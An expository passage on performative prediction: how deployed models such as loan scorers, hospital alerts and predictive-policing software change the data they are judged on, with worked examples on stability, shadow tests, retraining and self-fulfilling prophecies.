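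Logistic regression with a penalty has the strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss that the theorem requires, but neural networks usually do not. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) handle this by describing a model in terms of its predictions instead of its parameters, because squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when it is not in a network's parameters. They prove that retraining then settles on one set of predictions. If the possible networks do not include every blend of two others, they prove that it settles close to a stable model.

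In return, they need a stricter limit on how the data respond. They assume that deploying a model can change how common existing kinds of case are, but can't create new kinds. The simulated applicants above violate this assumption because they move to feature values that nobody had. Mofakhami and colleagues instead consider someone who edits and resubmits a social media post after an automatic filter rejects it. They model the edit by replacing the values of some features with values drawn from the original data. In experiments with this kind of response, their neural networks reached stable models.

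### Shadow tests at a stable model

Suppose the bank has settled at 0.267 and an engineer proposes 0.4 as a candidate. On the incumbent's data, the candidate's shadow score is 0.197, while the incumbent's loss is 0.179. The bank would therefore reject the candidate, even though its loss once deployed would be 0.170.

The same thing happens at every stable model. By definition, a stable model has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, among the models that retraining can choose from. A shadow test uses that same data, so it cannot show whether another of those models would do better once deployed, however long it runs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

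A candidate can still win the shadow test if it predicts repayment better than the incumbent on the incumbent's own data. A new model that also used applicants' rent payments might do so. But a candidate will lose if its only advantage is the data its deployment would produce.

How much the bank gives up by staying at the stable model depends on how far that model is from the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most

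2L_zε/γ

where L_z is the most by which the loss can change when a case moves by one unit.

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d², because the loss curves upwards by at least γ. In the loan example, it is higher by 0.018. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd, which can reduce its loss by at most L_zεd. In the example, the reduction is 0.027. This reduction must be at least as large as the initial difference in loss, or the model would not be optimal. So (γ/2)d² is at most L_zεd, and dividing by d gives the bound. If the bank considers only models whose predictions lie between 0 and 100%, L_z is 1 and the bound is 0.25, while the true distance is 0.133.

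The bound means that a stable model is close to optimal when feedback is weak, but it is hard to use. The bank needs to know ε, which it can't learn from the log of one fixed model. The bound also limits the distance between two models, which is a poor guide to the difference in their losses. Perdomo and colleagues give a separate bound on that difference, which is 0.56 in the loan example. The true difference is 0.009, and even the worst model the bank is considering, −0.5, has a deployed loss only about 0.41 above that of the optimal model.

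They also prove that deployed loss can be shaped like an upside-down bowl even when ρ is below 1. Retraining can then settle on the worst model available. Suppose salary affects repayment only through the loan terms the bank offers, so that μ is 0, and let ε be 0.6. The bank starts with the model 0.5, which predicts that everyone with a salary will repay and nobody else will.

| Incumbent | Its deployed loss | Retrained model | Its shadow score | Its deployed loss |
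|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.3 | 0.160 | 0.232 |
| 0.3 | 0.232 | 0.18 | 0.218 | 0.244 |
| 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.108 | 0.238 | 0.248 |

In every round, the retrained model beats the incumbent in the shadow test but, once deployed, does worse than the incumbent did. The models approach 0, which predicts one half for everyone and has a deployed loss of 0.25, the highest of any model in this example.

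The applicants might see it differently. Under the first model, 80% of those with a salary repay and 20% of those without, and the whole difference comes from the terms the bank gives them. Under the stable model, half of each group repays. The first model has a lower loss only because it makes people's outcomes easier to predict. A model of −0.5, which favours applicants without a salary, would have the same loss.

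## Strong feedback and several learners

Perdomo and colleagues' proof that retraining settles applies to one company whose model has a weak, gradual effect on the data. Their example of an abrupt effect is an outcome that is 1 if the prediction θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Suppose θ is the predicted pass rate for a group of pupils whose input data are identical. If θ is below 50%, their school gives them all tutors, and they all pass. Otherwise none of them gets a tutor, and they all fail.

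Retraining alternates forever between predictions of 0 and 1, each with the maximum squared error of 1. No prediction is stable. Simon's argument that a correct forecast exists doesn't apply here, because it requires a continuous curve, which has to meet the diagonal, and this curve jumps across it.

The optimal prediction is one half, with a deployed loss of 0.25. If the school uses that prediction, nobody gets a tutor and everybody fails, so a candidate that predicts 0 scores perfectly in shadow mode. Once the school acts on that candidate, everybody gets a tutor and passes, and the candidate's loss is 1.

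### Decisions made at a cut-off

The jump comes from the school's cut-off. A pupil with a score of 49% gets a tutor and a pupil with 51% does not, so a small change in a pupil's score can change her chance of passing by the full effect of tutoring. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that public schools often use such cut-offs to choose whom to help. They cite an earlier study of Wisconsin schools as showing a jump in the chance of graduating at the cut-off, but do not give its size.

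A jump for each pupil does not always mean a jump in the data as a whole. If 10,000 pupils have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100%, lowering every score by one point puts about 100 more of them below the cut-off. The data change quickly as the model changes, but not all at once. But if the model uses only a few yes-or-no questions, 3,000 pupils might share a score of exactly 50%, and the slightest reduction would give all of them a tutor.

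### Stable models that are hard to find

Strong feedback is less destructive when the data respond gradually rather than in jumps. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model then exists however strong the feedback is, provided that the parameters stay within fixed limits and the loss is continuous and convex (its curve never bends downwards). Retraining may still fail to reach that model.

Suppose the mayor in the earlier poll example now loses 1.5 points for every point the published figure is above 40%, and gains 1.5 for every point it is below. The only forecast that comes true is 48%, and with squared error, ρ is 1.5. Retraining fails here. If the pollster publishes 60% and then keeps publishing the latest result as his next forecast, his figures go to 30%, 75% and 7.5%, each further from 48% than the last. The problem is still easy to solve. If he moves only halfway towards each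 result, his figures go from 60% to 45%, 48.75% and 47.8%, and settle at 48%.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a cleverer method could always find a stable model when ρ is above 1. They proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. Solving one is like walking through a huge building in which each room has at most one door in and one door out. A visitor who starts in a room with only a door out and keeps walking must eventually reach a room with no door out, because the number of rooms is finite and she can never re-enter one. She can see at once where each door leads, but the walk may pass through more rooms than any computer could check, and nobody knows a shortcut that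 works in every such building. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own, is PPAD-complete. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

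Finding a stable model can be hard even when the loss is squared error, the data shift linearly with the parameters, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. Without the limits on the parameters, this would only require solving linear equations, which computers do quickly, but the limits mean a method must also work out which parameters end up at 0 or 1.

The more precision the company wants, the closer to 1 the hard cases begin. If it accepts a model that others can beat by up to 0.001 on its own data, some cases with ρ of about 1.07 are already hard. Anagnostides and colleagues also found a fast method for a very narrow band just above 1, so the problem does not become hard exactly at ρ = 1, where retraining fails.

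These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every system with ρ above 1 (unless every PPAD problem is easy), but they do not show that a particular bank's problem is hard. The poll has a ρ of 1.5 but is trivial to solve, partly because it involves only one number. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard the problem is in ordinary strategic classification, where applicants change their records to get a better decision, but suspect it may be easier.

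A second result is closer to the bank's position, since the bank does not know its distribution map. If a method can learn only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining on that model's data would produce, the number of models it must try grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case, even for a rough answer. This bound does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If each additional parameter increased the number of trials by 10%, a model with 100 parameters would need nearly 14,000 times as many trials as a model with none. For each trial, the bank would have to deploy a model and wait for borrowers to respond. A shadow test cannot replace those trials, because its data come from the incumbent model whichever candidate it scores.

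A company could instead bring ρ below 1 by adding a penalty to the loss, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to do this may remove the stable models worth finding.

### Mixing models at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the company use more than one model. For each decision, the company draws a model at random from a fixed list and acts on that model's prediction. They call this mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. The loss is averaged over all the models in the mixture, so the mixture need not have the lowest loss under any one of them.

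They build the list using a no-regret learning method. In each round t, the company deploys a model θₜ and observes a case zₜ. After T rounds, its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret = [ℓ(z₁; θ₁) + … + ℓ(z_T; θ_T)] − the lowest total any one θ achieves on the same cases

With a no-regret method, the average regret per round approaches zero, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the next case. Many such methods exist for convex losses. If the loss is strongly convex, one of them is to refit the model each round to all the data collected so far.

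Suppose the company gives each of its T models an equal chance of being drawn. The mixture's expected loss is then the average of each model's expected loss on its own data. Each observed case zₜ is drawn from the data that θₜ produces, so on average the observed losses equal the expected ones. The same is true of the losses that any fixed rival would have had on those cases. By the definition of regret, no rival's average loss on the observed cases is lower than the sequence's by more than Regret/T, so no rival can improve on the mixture by more than that in expectation. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, because the method was already designed for an opponent who could respond in any way.

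The school can do this by predicting the average result of all past years. If it starts at 0, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They soon alternate between exactly one half, after which everybody fails, and slightly less, after which everybody passes. Half the results are 1 and half are 0, so any fixed θ has a loss of 1/4 + (θ − 1/2)². No single model can get below 1/4, and the mixture's loss also approaches 1/4.

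| Years | Regret | Regret per year | Limit that Farina and Perdomo guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0079 |

The method works, but a school that gets one set of results a year would wait a long time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), also by Farina and Perdomo, gives methods that need few deployments. It also shows that a stable mixture can yield a single stable model under the older conditions, which are that the loss is well behaved and the data respond gradually. The school does not meet these conditions. Its predictions average slightly below one half, so if it used that average as a single model, everybody would pass, and retraining on those results would produce a prediction of 1.

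A mixture's stability is little evidence that it is good for anyone. Under the school's stable mixture, pupils who look identical get a tutor or not by chance, and about half of them fail. If the school instead predicted a 49% chance of passing for every pupil, they would all get a tutor and pass, and the deployed loss would be 0.26, barely above the minimum of 0.25. But that model is unstable, because retraining on its results would change the prediction to 100% and every pupil would lose their tutor.

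The school's mixture has nearly the lowest possible loss, but not all stable solutions do. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with examples in which stable solutions have the highest deployed loss, as the bank's did when its loan terms alone made salaried applicants more likely to repay. They leave open when stable solutions are also optimal.

A shadow test on the mixture's pooled results would favour no candidate, because Farina and Perdomo define stability that way. The log would show the effect of tutoring only if somebody separated the pupils by the model the school had drawn for them.

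### Several companies retraining at once

Companies rarely have an environment to themselves. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bank that tightens its approval threshold, which leads more applicants to try other banks. Those banks then see different applicants although their own models have not changed, and to each of them the change looks like external drift.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to companies whose data depend on everybody's models. They prove that the models settle when all the companies retrain at the same time, provided that each loss is well behaved and the combined feedback is weak enough. Farina and Perdomo give the condition on feedback as

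√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ²) < 1

where ρᵢ is company i's feedback strength, measured against changes in all n models and not only its own.

One of Narang and colleagues' examples is a group of mapping apps that forecast travel times. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes when every app forecasts 30. Each minute an app adds to its forecast deters some of its users, which shortens the trip by 0.6 minutes. Every evening, each app changes its forecast to that day's actual time. If there is only one app and it first forecasts 32 minutes, the trip takes 28.8 minutes on the first day, then 30.7, then 29.6. The forecast error shrinks by 40% a day.

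With two such apps, both starting at 32, the trip takes 27.6 minutes, then 32.9, 26.5 and 34.1. Each app's ρ is about 0.85, which is low enough for the error to shrink if there were only one company. The combined ρ is 1.2, so the error grows by 20% a day.

Neither app would discover this by testing on its own, even in a live trial. While the other app holds its forecast at 30, the first app's error shrinks by 40% a day, and its engineers conclude that retraining is safe. They learn less from a shadow test, because their candidate model redirects no drivers. The log also depends on the model the rival was using that month. If the rival replaces that model, the shadow score is out of date, even for a candidate that would have had no effect on traffic. The log also omits any retraining the rival would do in response to traffic changes caused by deploying the candidate.

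Smaller updates help up to a point. If the two apps move their forecasts only halfway towards each day's travel time, their error shrinks by 90% a day. With five apps, each with the same influence as one of these two, halfway steps make the forecasts keep swinging by the same amount, and with six the swings grow. This depends on the apps' total influence, so dividing the same drivers among more apps would change nothing.

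Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied this interaction between step size and total influence in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. In their model, several learners predict the same outcome, and the outcome moves against each prediction in proportion to that learner's influence. Each learner repeatedly adjusts nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For any given influences, the learners settle if their steps are small enough. But for any fixed step size, their behaviour can become chaotic once total influence is large enough, even with only two features. Because the weights are bounded, the swings cannot keep growing as they did in the apps' forecasts.

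Chaos here means that there are infinitely many starting points from which any two sequences of models repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart again. A small error in measuring the current models can therefore ruin a forecast of later ones, even though the update rule contains no randomness. A single learner can produce chaos if it has enough influence.

Piliouras and Yu suggest hedge funds as an example, with each fund's capital as its influence. The comparison is loose, because a fund that expects a price to rise will usually buy and push the price up, while outcomes in their model always move against the prediction. Traffic fits the model better. Piliouras and Yu offer proofs and simulations, which do not show how often real markets or roads cross the threshold.

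Farina and Perdomo's result also extends to any number of companies. If each company uses a no-regret method on its own data, they can reach a stable mixture by drawing one past round at random and all using their models from that round. They must share the draw because their models developed in response to one another, and competing banks are unlikely to arrange that. The result is easier to apply to the past. No bank would have had a noticeably lower average loss by using one fixed model on the data it saw, although actually using that model would have changed the data that it and its competitors saw.

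### Environments that remember earlier models

So far, the data have depended only on the models currently in use. But a borrower's debts may come from loans that she took out under three different models, and a listener's taste in music may reflect years of recommendations. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, studied environments of this kind and extended Perdomo and colleagues' results on retraining to them. Farina and Perdomo summarize the rule by which the data change as

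Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ)

In each round, a share α of the data reflects the current model, and the rest carries over from before. If α is 0.2 and a round lasts a year, 20% of the shift to a new model's data has happened after one year, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

Memory can reduce the swings in predictions from retraining. If the school's results followed this rule with α = 0.2, and the prediction and pass rate both started at 0, its predictions would be 0, 0.2, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.47, 0.58 and so on. After the initial rise, they would stay between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of jumping between 0 and 1, but there would still be no stable model.

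Memory also delays the evidence of harm. Suppose the bank in the loan example has long used the model 0, and ε is −0.25, so that predictions partly defeat themselves. The candidate 0.4 has a shadow score of 0.25 and an eventual deployed loss of 0.33. With α = 0.2, its loss is 0.266 after a year in use and 0.304 after five. A one-year live trial would reveal only a fifth of the gap that the shadow test missed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a suitable measure, long-term performative risk, which is a model's loss once the data have settled under its continued use.

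The shadow log also no longer reflects even the incumbent's own effects. If the bank deploys the model 0.4 and begins a new shadow test a year later, four fifths of the data still reflect the old model. The model 0.2, now a candidate, scores 0.218 in that test, but it scores 0.25 if the bank repeats the test with the same two models after the data have settled.

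## Records altered by the decisions they are used to judge

Hospitals usually judge a prediction model by comparing its predictions with what later happened to the patients. Once staff act on the predictions, a useful warning can look like a false alarm in the records, as with the readmission model, and a harmful prediction can look correct.

### A hospital alert before and after launch

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in a month, and 100 of them will deteriorate unless staff intervene. A new alert flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. In a silent trial nobody sees the flags, so all 100 deteriorate. The records show that 40% of the flags were correct and that the alert caught 80% of the cases.

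The hospital then turns the alert on. Staff check everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations in that group. Now 40 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorate, along with the 20 the alert missed. Only 20% of the alerts look right, and the alert seems to catch 67% of cases (40 of 60). It looks worse on both measures, although it flags the same patients and total deteriorations have dropped from 100 to 60.

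The better the staff respond, the worse the alert looks.

| Share of the 80 cases that staff prevent | Patients who deteriorate | Alerts that look right | Cases the alert seems to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (silent trial) | 100 | 40% | 80% |
| One fifth | 84 | 32% | 76% |
| Half | 60 | 20% | 67% |
| All | 20 | 0% | 0% |

The live records would look the same if this alert were useless. At a hypothetical second hospital, only 60 patients would deteriorate without the alert. The alert flags 200 patients, including 40 of those 60, and the staff's response makes no difference. Both hospitals record 40 deteriorations among the 200 flagged patients and 20 among the other 800. Switching the alert off would harm 40 patients a month at the first hospital and nobody at the second.

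The silent trial is the better guide to how well the alert finds patients in danger. It also shows that staff could prevent at most 80 deteriorations by acting on the flags, but not how many they would prevent. Its figures still reflect some treatment, because doctors and nurses act on their own judgement throughout. If that treatment kept 30 of the flagged patients from deteriorating, the trial would count them as false alarms even though they had been in danger.

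*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring how a model behaves when conditions differ from its training data, but argues that hospitals should judge clinical AI by whether patients do better. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, cites a finding by Tikhomirov and colleagues that no formal guidance exists for silent trials in healthcare. The review also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use, so it is hard to say how often hospitals mistake a successful alert for a failing one.

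### Refitting the alert

A hospital that sees its alert's figures fall may refit the model to the latest records. Those records show that 20% of the flagged group deteriorated, so the new model rates the group at 20% risk. That estimate is accurate for patients who are getting extra care. But if the hospital's threshold for flagging patients is 30%, the new model flags no one in the group. The extra care stops, and 100 patients deteriorate the next month.

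A silent trial would have favoured the refitted model. While staff still act on the old alert, the refitted model's average squared error for the flagged group is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the old model. Once the refitted model takes over and the extra care stops, its error rises to 0.28.

The next refit gives a risk of 40%, which turns the alert back on. The hospital then alternates between 60 and 100 deteriorations a month, much as the school alternated between tutoring all its pupils and tutoring none. Pooling the records of all past months does not solve the problem, because the estimated risk then hovers around 30% and the alert is on about half the time.

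Retraining is most likely to remove the alert when staff respond to it well. With a 30% cut-off, the alert remains if they prevent up to a quarter of the 80 cases and disappears if they prevent more.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that a score fitted to outcomes the old score influenced is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one. It also shows that, with repeated updating, the scores can either oscillate or settle on one that predicts the outcomes of its own use.

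The alert settles in this way if staff do more as the score rises, instead of acting only above a cut-off. For example, a score of 40% might lead them to prevent half of the flagged group's cases, a score of 20% a quarter, and other scores in proportion. With monthly refits, the score then goes from 40% to 20%, 30% and 25%, and settles at about 27%. That figure is correct in the sense that 27% of the group deteriorate when staff see a score of 27%. But a doctor who reads it as the risk without extra care will underestimate that risk, which is still 40%. About 73 patients a month deteriorate in total, compared with 60 if the hospital had never refitted the model.

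Liley and colleagues support their argument with theory and toy examples, not hospital data. One of their remedies is to leave a group of patients unscored, which is in effect an experiment.

### Harmful predictions that come true

The alert prompts treatment, which makes its predictions less likely to come true. When a prediction instead leads doctors to withhold treatment, it can help bring about the outcome it predicted, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

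In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using less of it. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and it reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the better outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the hospital now treats only patients who cannot benefit.

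Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's score. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survivors, slow-growing | Six-month survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model looks better at telling who will survive.

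Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a result for a simple setting with one treatment and a model that uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before the model was deployed, the hospital treated either everybody or nobody. It now treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. The mix of patients stays the same, and the outcome is not certain in either group. If the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall after deployment.

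If the hospital used to treat nobody, the new policy can only raise the outcome rate in the group with the higher predicted rate. If it used to treat everybody, the policy can only lower the rate in the other group. Either change moves the groups apart in the direction the model predicted. This happens however accurate the model was beforehand, so a high AUC on past data does not prevent it.

A model harms patients if it takes a treatment away from a group the treatment helps, or gives one to a group the treatment hurts. In this simple setting, a hospital can tell which has happened from the change in AUC if it knows what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before.

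| What the model predicts | Treated before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row and the hospital alert in the bottom row. If patients are scored only by whether the alert flagged them, the alert's AUC falls from 0.83 in the silent trial to 0.75 in use, which is a sign of success.

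Real wards rarely fit the table, because doctors were already treating some patients and not others, and because the mix of patients changes. The table still shows that "high AUC is good" is an unsafe rule. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest another way to interpret an evaluation of a widely used sepsis model by Wong and colleagues (2021). A model can perform poorly in use because it predicts badly or because staff acted on its warnings and saved people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation applies to the sepsis model.

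Calibration is a more sensitive check. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates, so that, for example, 40% of patients given a 40% chance of surviving do survive. The radiotherapy model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, but only 20% survived after deployment, so a calibration check would have revealed a change. But the alert also loses its calibration, because it helps patients. We can therefore use the check to tell that outcomes have changed, but not whether the cause was the model's use, a change in the patients or something else.

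Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in the same simple setting, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any group's outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes too far, because treatment decisions can also affect outcomes that the model does not predict. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and they would have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the policy.

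Refitting would restore the radiotherapy model's calibration and make the harm harder to notice. The new model would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would look like an even better reason not to treat them. The hospital would keep withholding treatment, 20% would still survive, and further refits would change nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable.

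The evidence is mathematical and includes no data from a deployed model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated a range of treatment effects and found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1, so the problem does not require extreme assumptions. They point to a practice with the same structure in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect treatment to be futile. The paper does not show that this practice has harmed anyone.

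### Retraining in simulated hospitals

Akhil Vaid and colleagues used real records from 130,000 critical care admissions at two American health systems to simulate the effects of updating predictive models (HealthDay, *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, 2023). The simulated hospitals retrained a model already in use, introduced a second model after the first, or ran two models at once. After retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted death (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell by 9 to 39%. No updating method maintained performance in every situation.

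ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) describes simulated models that predicted death and acute kidney injury. Using one such model could distort the records used to train the other. Suppose a kidney alert prompts doctors to act early, and some patients who would have died survive. The predictions of a death model trained on those records would reflect the lower risk that kidney patients face with the alert on. A silent trial of the death model would not reveal this, because the kidney alert stays on throughout. If the hospital later turned the alert off, the death model would start to underestimate the risk.

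A hospital can look for such effects only if it knows which patients its models influenced. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking those patients. The size of the losses in the study is less certain than their existence, because the study is a simulation and the size depends on how the researchers assume staff respond.

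*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies wrong predictions that bring about the predicted outcome. In its example, a model wrongly marks an intensive care patient as terminally ill. Doctors move her to palliative care, and she dies sooner than she otherwise would have, which makes the wrong prediction look correct in the records.

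Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, and the model flags 80 of them along with 90 who would have lived. In a silent trial, 47% of its flags are right. If the model is then deployed and every flagged patient dies, 80 despite the flag and 90 because of it, the records show that 100% of the flags were right. The model also seems to have caught 170 of 190 deaths, or 89%.

Adam and colleagues note that silent trials cannot capture this feedback, so they simulated it with about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients. Their models predicted death within 48 hours. They trained each model on the earliest years, retrained it every year up to 2019 and tested it on the following year's patients. In the main experiments, they assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm was recorded as a death.

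The choice of cut-off made a large difference. The cut-off with the best initial balance between missed cases and false alarms wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A stricter one, which wrongly flagged 9%, scored slightly lower on that balance at first but gave better predictions on average after 2002. Flexible models deteriorated most. When a model initially flagged 20% of survivors, a neural network with four hidden layers got worse much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false deaths more closely.

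Whether a hospital keeps its old records also matters. In a separate test on income data, frequent retraining did more damage than occasional retraining when new records replaced old ones, but not when the model kept all its original data.

On a set of credit records, none of the three software methods tested for detecting wrong labels found them better than chance. The best remedy on the hospital data was the crude one of leaving out every patient the model had flagged when retraining it. Adam and colleagues designed this rule for false alarms that come true, and they say that prevented outcomes need other methods. Still, the rule would protect the hospital alert for a while. If the hospital kept its silent-trial records and left out patients flagged after launch, the estimated risk for that group would stay at 40%, even if the true risk changed.

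Real doctors overrule some false alarms, so the main results probably exaggerate the damage. When the researchers let only some of the false alarms come true, the models deteriorated less.

There is much less evidence from deployed systems. Adam and colleagues cite one example from outside medicine, an analysis by Malik (2020) of the house price estimates on Zillow, an American property website. Malik concluded that the estimates had amplified errors in house prices, particularly by pushing prices up when they were too high.

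### Patrols that produce their own records

In the hospital examples, decisions change what happens to people. Decisions can also distort the records by determining which events anyone sees. Parole boards, for example, learn only whether the prisoners they released reoffended.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this problem mathematically for software that decides where to send police patrols. Such software learns from recorded crimes, some reported by residents and others discovered by officers on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where the software sends them.

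The simplest version has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each morning she picks one at random, with chances in proportion to the crimes already on record. If A has 60 records and B has 40, she goes to A with 60% probability. She adds any crime she discovers to that neighbourhood's total. Her presence does not deter crime, and she discovers it at the true rate.

Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share of the patrols eventually settles at a random level, whose distribution depends only on the starting records. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, A's final share will be 60% on average and will usually be between 50 and 70%. Sending more patrols never reveals that the crime rates are equal. An officer who chose where to patrol by tossing a fair coin every morning would find this out.

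If the rates differ even slightly, the model predicts that one neighbourhood will eventually get all the patrols. For example, if an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, patrols eventually go only to B. But if each neighbourhood starts with 100 records, B's total has to grow by a factor of roughly 30 billion before B gets even 90% of the patrols. For two similar neighbourhoods, the lasting effect of the starting records is therefore the more realistic worry.

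The process is much faster when crime rates differ more and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. If patrols should be proportional to crime, the first area should have received 56.7% of them. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of patrols moved towards 100%.

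Reports from residents reduce the problem because they come in no matter where officers patrol. When reports and discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60% of the patrols, close to 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, regardless of patrols. In further simulations with the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other cities then used, the patrol shares varied widely from run to run and remained unreliable even with many reports from residents.

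A shadow test on such records would score the less accurate candidate higher. If neighbourhoods A and B have the same amount of crime but 90% of patrols go to A, officers will discover about nine crimes in A for every one in B. A candidate that correctly predicts equal crime will score worse against those records than one that predicts nine times as much in A.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. The more often patrols visit a neighbourhood, the more of its discoveries the software ignores. Suppose officers make 900 visits to neighbourhood A and 100 to neighbourhood B, and discover a crime on one visit in ten in both. That gives 90 records for A and 10 for B. If the software keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, each has nine, which correctly shows equal crime. Crimes reported by residents do not need this correction.

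In the simulations, this correction brought the simple model to about the right shares and made PredPol's predictions fluctuate around them. It changes only the software's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the program's code. But Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if officers don't discover crime at its true rate. For example, if officers stop and search more people per visit in A, they will find more crime there per visit, and the correction won't remove that bias. All these results come from theory and simulation, as do the earlier PredPol findings they build on (Lum and Isaac, 2016).

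The correction also works only if some patrols go to each neighbourhood. If the software always chose the neighbourhood with the most records, officers would discover nothing in the other, and there would be no records from it to keep. The hospital alert has the same problem. Staff check every patient it flags, so after launch its records contain no flagged patient who went without extra care.

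## What logged data can still establish

A log made under one incumbent model can give a range for a candidate's deployed loss, but not the exact value. To calculate the range, the bank has to know how much its data could change when it switches models.

### A limit on the gap

The shadow score and the deployed loss both average the candidate's loss, but over different sets of cases. Suppose deploying the candidate would lead every applicant to pay off £100 of debt, and a £100 change in an applicant's debts changes the candidate's loss for that applicant by at most 0.01. Then the two averages differ by at most 0.01.

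In the theory's terms, deploying the candidate moves the data by at most ε × |θ₁ − θ₀|, and each unit of movement changes the loss by at most L_z. Therefore

|PR(θ₁) − DPR(θ₀, θ₁)| ≤ L_z × ε × |θ₁ − θ₀|

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, derive this bound and use it to search for the optimal model.

Engineers can often work out L_z in advance, because they choose the loss function it depends on. But some scores have no finite L_z. If a driving score is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, moving another car by a centimetre can change the score from 0 to 1. For bounded losses, Jagadeesan and colleagues note that a different measure of the change in the data also works. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and deployment changes at most 3% of cases, the deployed loss is within 0.03 of the shadow score, however much those cases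 change.

Small changes to a model are safer to judge in shadow mode because the largest possible gap shrinks with the distance |θ₁ − θ₀|. If L_z stays the same, halving that distance halves the largest possible gap. Distance between parameters is a poor measure of change for neural networks, because two networks with very different weights can make the same decisions. Mofakhami and colleagues compare predictions instead, which suits neural networks better.

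For a traffic app, Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest thinking of ε as proportional to the number of users, so the same change to a router is harder to judge in shadow mode if 1,600 drivers will follow it than if 16 will.

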